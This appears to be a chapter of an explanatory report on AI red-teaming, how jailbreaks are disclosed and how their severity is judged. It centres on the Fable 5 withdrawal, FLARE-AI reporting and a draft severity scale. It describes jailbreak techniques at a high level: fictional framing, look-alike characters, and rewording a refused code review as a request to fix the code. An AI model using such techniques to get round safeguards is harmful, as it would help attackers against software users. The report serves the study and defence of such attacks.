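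The researchers also tested whether the attacker's instructions affect how often it succeeds. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk either very broadly or very specifically than when they were in between. Attacks also succeeded more often with instructions that included examples, and less often with instructions that explicitly defined harm. These last two findings are less certain, because they depend on differences among only five original texts. Human testers might also respond differently, although the patterns held when the researchers repeated the test with a leading model.

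Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without seeing the instructions the testers received. This goes too far when testers find an exploit, since the exploit works regardless of their instructions. The conclusion is much more reasonable when they find nothing, because the instructions may have steered them away from a flaw.

Critics also object to how little companies publish. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues that companies advertise the safety of their models based on internal red-teaming that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, system cards often left out methods and sometimes did not even name the outside evaluators. Most evaluators had only ordinary user access. When evaluators had deeper access, developers could influence the timing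 and scope of the assessment and what became public.

The evaluators also depend on the developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. This matters even if everyone behaves honestly. When Anthropic decided that none of the 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1 counted, it was judging its own product under its own policy, and Trajectory Labs had a commercial reason not to object.

Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, since certain details could help attackers. Even the organizers of the 2023 DEF CON event, who wanted testing to be much more open, accepted that security and intellectual property sometimes require it to be private. Developers have also published more since the Stanford brief came out, including Anthropic's account of the 11 candidate breaks.

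When independence is in question, companies mostly point to the outsiders they bring in. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks. This should help Microsoft find problems that its own staff would miss, as the Khmer example suggests. It does less to make the testing independent, because Microsoft still runs the alliance.

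### The proposal for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that companies give auditors secure access to private information, so that the auditors can check the companies' claims without publishing everything. Depending on the audit, they might examine a model's internals, training processes and governance records, or interview staff. The public would get a summary of their conclusions, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. An auditor with this access could read the transcripts of the 11 candidate breaks and give a second opinion on them.

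The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all developers of leading models.
- Level 2 adds more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole organization. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
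- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Audit findings would also expire when the conditions behind them changed, for example after a major update. This would address the snapshot problem, though only if auditors could keep up with the updates.

Deciding how to pay auditors is the hardest part. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to prevent major frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position because only a few companies build leading AI models. The paper suggests public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. It also calls for research into other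 ways to pay auditors. Without a solution, auditors could become dependent on developers, as critics say commissioned red-teamers already are.

### Criticism of public jailbreaking

Independent testers get attention for jailbreaks that are quick, funny or shocking. A screenshot of a chatbot swearing spreads more easily than a careful account of 200 failed attempts. Prizes can also distort priorities. The 2025 contest rewarded contestants for how many successful attacks they found and how quickly, which encourages them to reuse a good template instead of looking for a new one.

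A large collection of attacks can have little variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be one attack repeated many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but a copy with one changed word would have stayed in. Automated red-teaming has the same problem, since a program can repeat an attack much faster than a person can.

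Academics have similar trouble. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for attacking models. One interviewee had used a well-known collection with more than 100 labeled harmful actions and found that most repeated the same actions in different words. Ten built on existing collections, often because others in their field had used them. Reusing collections makes results easier to compare but also passes on their creators' ideas about which harms matter.

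The interviews support the complaint that such testing rarely measures harm. Twenty interviewees treated red-teaming mainly as a search for prompts that work, and judged the prompts by success rate and coverage. Nineteen studied only single messages, so their work would miss attacks that escalate over several messages. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, though one said that only a professional could judge some answers. Another said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions.

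Interviewees disagreed even about simple cases. Two could not decide whether a model that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had violated copyright. A third was unsure how to grade answers about smoking cannabis, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that researchers should ask who might be harmed and in what setting, and should involve vulnerable groups such as children and older people. This would make the results more useful, but testing would be slower and more expensive.

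The study's findings apply more to academics than to hobbyists or companies. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The academics had practical reasons to keep their work simple. One had helped run a contest with more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read.

Independent testers can partly justify repeating known jailbreaks. Retrying one after an update, in another language or on another company's model shows whether it still works, which developers should want to know even if they find it dull. Public attention also draws in people who would never apply for a testing contract. Testers still need to check the model's answer before reporting a success.

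Independent testing can also be systematic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, rather than counting successful prompts. Developers can't easily dismiss such a comparison as a stunt, and a company's red team couldn't produce one by testing only its own model.

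## How are jailbreaks disclosed?

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it within minutes, report it privately to the developer or keep quiet about it. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes later, on agreed terms. Many people who find jailbreaks try to do the same, but the practice developed around flaws in ordinary software, and jailbreaks differ from those in ways that affect almost every step of disclosure.

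### How software security does it

The finder sends the software's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker confirms it, decides how urgent it is, writes a fix and distributes it. Then one or both of them publish a description, which normally credits the finder. Finders often set a deadline so that a slow company can't delay publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives makers 90 days.

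Publishing a flaw shows customers that an update is urgent, lets other programmers check whether they have made the same mistake, and puts pressure on the maker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites earlier research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' fixes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

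*Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes an ordinary software attack on OpenAI by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI. In their account, they combined two serious flaws on July 25, 2026, to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's coding assistant to propose a change to that code. One flaw was in a program that decodes images, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, lacked a security fix for it. The researchers published their account 50 days after the attack, with a section on the affected versions and the patches, where anyone running one of those versions could see what to install.

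### Why jailbreaks fit badly

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model, adjusting a classifier or changing the system prompt. Any of these may make the jailbreak work less often without stopping it completely. Longpre and colleagues note that AI models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Customers of an online chatbot also can't easily see which version they are using, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce the original problem once the company has changed the chatbot. Other online services have this difficulty too, but their engineers can point to the code they corrected.

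iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a researcher's complaint about two jailbreaks for Claude that he had reported to Anthropic. The company marked both as resolved. Days before its stock market debut, he retried one of them, called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic does not answer his emails. The article gives only his side. If he is right, an outsider can't tell whether the company closed the report without fixing anything or an early fix stopped working in a later model.

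Many jailbreaks also affect several developers at once. Disclosure is already hard in ordinary software when many organizations have to act together. One example is PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, that became public in October 2026. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the episode to Dan Kaminsky's discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system, which many companies had to fix together in 2008. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to search the same widely used code. PHP's maintainers could write one fix for everyone, but when a jailbreak works on eight companies' chatbots, each company has to develop its own response.

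Before any formal response starts, the developer has to agree that there is a problem. A program that lets strangers read private files is clearly broken, but companies disagree about what a chatbot should refuse, and the same company may change its mind between models. Even when an answer clearly breaks the rules, the developer may treat it as an ordinary model failure rather than a security flaw that needs a formal response.

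The last difference is how easily other people can reuse what a tester publishes. Exploiting a published software flaw often takes some technical skill, but anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot. Shen and colleagues found that changing a few words can revive a prompt that the developer has blocked. However, an online chatbot's developer can change the product for everyone at once, whereas many customers take weeks to install a software patch, and attackers go after those who are late. This helps a lot if the change covers the whole technique, but much less if it covers only the published wording.

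### Posting it, or telling the developer first

The quickest way to disclose a jailbreak is to post it on social media. Pliny did this in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of models with downloadable weights. He said he had got them to produce instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in the same models. Dataconomy (2025) points out that Pliny went public instead of submitting his findings privately.

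Longpre and colleagues partly blame this habit on official reporting channels being hard to find. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels, and developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. That may explain why a newcomer posts a jailbreak on X, but it is less convincing for Pliny, who has taken part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge and heard from developers directly.

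Researchers more often tell the developers before publishing. One of them was working on ways to detect misbehaving AI agents and had written a prompt that made models generate realistic transcripts of such behavior. In September 2025 the researcher realized that the prompt could be adapted to bypass the models' safeguards. The researcher turned it into a universal jailbreak for one model in two or three hours, and within about three days it had worked on three of the four leading models tried. The researcher later tested it on 23 models from seven providers.

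Reporting the jailbreak was much harder than finding it. Some companies had no reporting channel that the researcher could find, and others had terms that made it difficult to coordinate with other developers. The researcher eventually published the results with a general description of the techniques but withheld the prompt, and offered a fuller version to affected developers and government safety institutes. By then, some developers had fixed the problem, while others had kept releasing new models without fixing it.

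### What the companies' channels accept

OpenAI's bug bounty invites hackers acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems. But such programs often exclude jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. Google's program for AI products accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines. Testers whose attacks produce content that breaks the rules have to use a separate channel.

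When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks because they were not individual bugs that it could directly fix. A security team that receives a report about stolen passwords can find the responsible code, but it can only pass on a report of a jailbreak that produces a rude poem to the people who train the model, who probably have thousands of similar examples.

The number of reports could also be very large. Grosse and Ebert's survey implies that roughly five million UK adults had tried to get around a refusal by mid-2024. If one in a hundred of them claimed a reward, developers would receive about 50,000 claims from the UK alone. Many would describe the same trick in different words, and someone would have to decide which were new.

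The companies' separate bounties for universal jailbreaks don't help someone who finds a narrow one. That person can only submit a content-reporting form and is unlikely to hear what happened.

### Going through a coordinator

When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them all. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for ordinary software for decades. It has also handled jailbreaks, including Inception, the one now in dispute between Anthropic and the researcher.

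CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes Inception, which uses fictional framing, and a second technique that someone else reported. Inception worked on chatbots from eight companies and the other technique on seven, with almost identical wording across chatbots. CERT/CC notified five of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on March 6, 2025. It notified Meta on March 18 and Elon Musk's X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five companies had 50 days to respond, about as long as Hacktron waited after its attack on OpenAI, but X had only 17.

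According to the published note, various companies supplied statements and changed their services, but its list of responses contains a statement only from DeepSeek. The company said that its model had made up the confidential details in the example, so nothing had leaked, and that it considered this "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, but also names it among the affected services when describing the jailbreak.

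The note lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as unknown. A reader could learn that Inception existed and roughly how it worked, but not which chatbots were still vulnerable, which is what customers most need from such a note in ordinary software. Still, CERT/CC got the report to companies that one person might have struggled to reach, and it left a dated public record that makes it much easier to see how long the companies have known about Inception.

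### FLARE-AI

To make reporting easier, Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Anthropic and Google each had one, OpenAI had two, and the other eight belonged to security organizations such as CERT/CC, AI incident databases, and other bodies that collect reports. The developers' forms accepted reports only about their own products, while the other eight accepted reports about any system. Some took only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, so testers had to decide which term applied to their finding before choosing a form.

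Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, a natural place to send an ordinary jailbreak, was the only one that did none of these.

The count of eight probably makes coordination look better than it is, because a policy can allow sharing even if no one shares. The eight include programs at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

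The forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on MITRE ATLAS's, which is for a catalog of attacks on AI systems. People are more likely to finish a short form, but it may leave out what the developer needs. Claude, for example, comes in many versions, with different settings, through Anthropic's website and other companies' products, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to. Recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to deal with first.

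Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who write reports wanted a simple form, while those who receive them wanted plenty of detail.

FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both with a form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. It begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the answers determine which questions come next. The third asks about child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the answer is yes, the form explains how to contact the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Among the 12 existing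 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

The form then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. It suggests recipients based on the affected model's name, and the reporter can choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators, or reach all of them with one submission. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, or not send it at all. By default, FLARE-AI does not require a name or keep a copy.

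FLARE-AI could have spared the researcher who tested 23 models much of the work of looking for addresses and filling in similar forms. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that it leads to more reports, faster handling or better coordination, and they leave those tests to future research. They presented it as an early demonstration, with commitments from several organizations to connect to it. Trial sessions helped improve the form by revealing confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but they could not show what happens after someone submits it.

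The consultation also had gaps. Most of the organizations were in North America or Europe, and many of the experts worked at the same institutions as the paper's authors. Hobbyists find many of the jailbreaks and are perhaps the least likely to fill in a form, but the list of participants has no category for them.

Sending one report to many recipients also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose that each of 20 organizations independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking an unfixed jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them does is

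1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. Longpre and colleagues recognize that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacked proper access controls. A tester could reduce the danger by first sending a description without the prompt, then giving the prompt only to companies that confirm they need it. This would bring back some of the work that FLARE-AI is meant to save.

### Publish now, later or never?

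In July 2026, Pliny said he was withholding a technique he called universal, citing the political climate. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon found a jailbreak, so a single finding could now take a leading model off the market. Outsiders can't judge a technique they haven't seen, and Anthropic had already disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Withholding the technique was still unusual for Pliny, who had made his name by publishing jailbreaks within hours.

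Pliny's older habit of publishing jailbreaks without waiting makes the most sense when a delay would achieve nothing. With GPT-OSS, for example, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded, and anyone with the weights could remove the refusals without Pliny's prompt. Publishing a jailbreak also lets other people check it and makes the report harder for a company to ignore. Some testers want more than a fix to one product. According to the news aggregator AInauten, Dave Kuszmar, who reported the Inception jailbreak to CERT/CC, has called for companies to release AI systems more slowly and be more open about them.

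Publishing a jailbreak immediately mostly warns people who can't use the warning to protect themselves. Website owners who hear of a flaw in PHP can restrict access to their sites until they have installed a fix. But if someone publishes a jailbreak that helps people write ransomware, the likely victims are hospitals and businesses that may never have used the chatbot. They have no way to switch off its vulnerable feature, and criminals can copy the prompt as soon as it is published.

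Delaying publication gives the developer time to respond, and a fixed date puts pressure on it to do so. This works well in software because the fix usually removes most of the danger. A jailbreak, however, may be nearly as dangerous at the end of a 90-day deadline as at the start if a small change to it gets around the fix or another affected company has done nothing. Extending the deadline until every affected developer has a reliable fix could delay publication indefinitely, and would let the slowest company decide when everyone else hears about the problem.

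Never publishing is easiest to defend when a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, since no later fix would undo the harm. But secrecy protects people only while nobody else finds the same technique. Pliny independently developed a jailbreak similar in approach to the one that grew out of the transcript generator. Criminals also spread jailbreaks themselves, as Trim did with his forum tutorial. The developers can't start working on a fix if the finder keeps the technique from them too.

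A tester can also keep the working prompt private and, after a deadline, publish which models it worked on, how often it worked, when the developers heard about it and what they did. The researcher with the transcript generator did most of this. Attackers can use even a list of vulnerable models to choose which chatbot to try first, but customers and governments can also see from it which companies have left a known problem unfixed.

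## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to decide how serious it is and how fast to respond. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to do this. Anthropic considered one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 minor, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. The government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with other companies.

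### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, which has fewer safeguards. The company had repeatedly described models of this class as too good at hacking for general release. It released Fable 5 anyway because of the model's safeguards, and in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Participants in the pre-launch bounty had found no universal jailbreak.

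Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, he disguised his requests with look-alike characters and fictional stories. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. At the end of June, it classed all the jailbreaks of the model reported by then as minor, presumably including his.

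The finding that led to the withdrawal came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

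Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Accounts of how the government found out rely on unnamed sources, and they differ. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source quoted by Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model.

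An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It prohibited access by any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., less than four days after the launch.

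Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

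### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the one exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

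This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic later gave about Trajectory Labs' findings on Fable 5.1, when it said only that weaker models could probably have done the same on their own. But it shows only that the answers in Amazon's report did not require special abilities. The researchers had used known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic described as relatively simple. If someone asked Fable 5 to fix more difficult code, it might reveal flaws that only a model of its class could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe any attempt to use it on harder targets.

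Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the researchers had asked for a fix, an explanation and a test to confirm the fix works, all of which defenders ask for every day. "That is not a guardrail bypass", she wrote. She added that nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed weakness and that trying to would make the model worse for defenders. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* quotes her calling the government's response "an own goal".

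It is reasonable to call the technique a jailbreak, even though Moussouris was right that the work was ordinary. Fable 5 refused the task in one wording and did it in another, and Anthropic says the technique got past a safeguard. That safeguard was part of the safety margin, which blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so a technique can be a jailbreak without doing any harm.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. Moussouris, who signed the letter, suggested protest T-shirts like the ones cryptographers wore in 1995, which were printed with computer code that the government classified as a munition.

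### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly issued the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

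Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified about the order in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said CAISI, the institute that tests models for the Commerce Department, is responsible for such assessments, but he gave no results.

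The government could reasonably argue that a short pause would have been a sensible precaution. Anthropic had said that the underlying model was too dangerous for the public, and only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from it. When somebody got past them with a simple change of wording, officials had reason to worry that a more determined attacker would get more out of the model. A few easy examples were not enough to rule that out, and the government had no agreed test to apply. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

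It is harder to see how this justified an order against one company's models when other companies' models could produce the same answers. An official told Axios that the government was not worried about other models because they were below the level set by Mythos. That reasoning makes sense if the government feared the model's full abilities, but less sense as a response to the specific findings in Amazon's report.

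Officials may also have had other reasons. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organizations access to Mythos. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If these accounts are right, some officials already wanted the decision, and the jailbreak was partly an opportunity to make it.

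Amazon has said little publicly about its motives. A spokesperson said that governments often consult the company about security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it does not share the details. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to want Anthropic's product withdrawn. It also hosts computer systems for a great many customers, who would be at risk if attackers got a better tool. It is unclear whether Jassy expected an export ban.

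### The legal basis of the order

The government did not publish the order, so lawyers had to work out its legal basis from news reports. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials call these notices "is-informed" letters and have often used them to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

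Kessler confirmed in his testimony that Anthropic had received an is-informed letter. He said that other departments review license applications but do not necessarily review such letters, and that they had not reviewed this one. The letter led to a worldwide shutdown because another rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

The department had used these letters before, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letters usually restrict dealings with particular foreign companies, but the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign national. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that the powers behind it were never meant for AI systems that people use over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code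 as protected speech in some cases, which might give a company a constitutional argument.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was transparent and based on technical facts. Without one, a company can't know in advance how serious a jailbreak has to be for the government to intervene.

### The fix and its cost

During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

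The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Even a small increase could be annoying. If the classifier wrongly blocked one additional request in 200, a programmer who sent 100 requests a day would get an extra false alarm every other day, on average. Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but she was right that defenders would lose some useful help.

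Resilient Cyber reported that CAISI had independently verified the 99 percent figure. Anthropic said only that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were that strong, the government's own testers may have been less alarmed than the order implied. However, this is Anthropic's account of the testers' opinion, and it came after the two sides had reached an agreement.

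### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

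| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
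| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert in prompting a week to reproduce, but then gives a professional hacker something no other tool can provide, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

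If G, B, W and D are the scores on the four axes, in the order of the table, the initial level is

0, if G = 0

level(G + B + W + D), if G > 0

where "level" converts the total into one of the five levels. The scorer may then raise the result but never lower it.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A CJS-4 is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times if it means five. Adding the scores suits this kind of scale. If each point represents a multiplication of one part of the risk by some factor, adding points multiplies the parts together, as with logarithms.

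However, adding the scores could overrate a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. Such a jailbreak adds almost no risk, however easy it is to use, but high scores on the other three axes could outweigh its zero for capability gain. A famous prompt that produced only textbook material might then be rated as serious. The rule that scoring ends when capability gain is zero prevents this.

Jailbreaks with the same total can also differ greatly in severity. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, but the first might reveal a critical flaw in widely used software, while the second might give slight help with a few routine tasks. This is one reason to let the scorer raise the level. Anthropic's examples include jailbreaks that expose a new critical flaw in widely used software, jailbreaks that the developer can't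 fix soon, and jailbreaks that become much worse when combined with another.

The discoverability axis gives testers some influence over the rating. A difficult jailbreak scores 0 on that axis if the tester keeps it confidential and gets the full score if the tester posts it. Publishing can therefore raise a jailbreak's level even if the model's behavior doesn't change. That is reasonable, since more people can then use the jailbreak, but developers could also blame the tester for a high rating.

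### The Log4Shell example

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes several of the examples Anthropic published with the draft. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A prompt that produces a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples involve Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. In the first, a jailbroken model finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a serious rating. In the second, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the second rating is lower because other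 tools have improved.

For Log4Shell, the lower rating is clearly right, because defenders have had years to install the fix and the scanners that help attackers find the flaw also help defenders remove it. But the baseline can also rise because other AI models have become better at attacking, which lowers the jailbreak's rating even though potential victims may be no better protected.

Amazon's finding, for example, would be a CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are conclusive, because they showed no capability gain, even though the technique was extremely easy to use. But one of the models in the comparison was Opus 4.8, which the forum user Trim was building into his hacking tool that same month. A jailbreak that makes Fable 5 only as useful to criminals as Opus 4.8 adds little danger, but the existing danger may not be small.

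### Who sets the baseline?

The capability gain depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's draft lists scanners, public collections of exploits and similar resources, and its June 30 post explicitly includes weaker AI models. It is less clear whether a rival model counts if it would help attackers only after being jailbroken too.

Severity ratings could differ greatly depending on whether scorers count what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a rival model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests in July, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. If scorers count anything an attacker can get for $300, the least protected of the capable models sets the baseline for all the others. A company with strong safeguards could then rate a jailbreak of its own model as harmless because a competitor's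 safeguards were weak. But if scorers ignore jailbroken rivals, they will exaggerate how much the attacker gains.

A scorer also needs to know how easily the weaker model found the flaw. Finding a flaw on the first try is much more useful than finding it once in 100 tries among many false alarms. Anthropic's draft accounts for this for the jailbroken model, by lowering the capability gain if an expert has to sort good answers from bad ones. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to the baseline. In its account of the tests, Anthropic does not say how many tries the weaker models got or whether they had hints about where to look.

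A scorer cannot give a jailbreak of a leading model a low score just because the jailbreak is complicated, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

### Who does the scoring?

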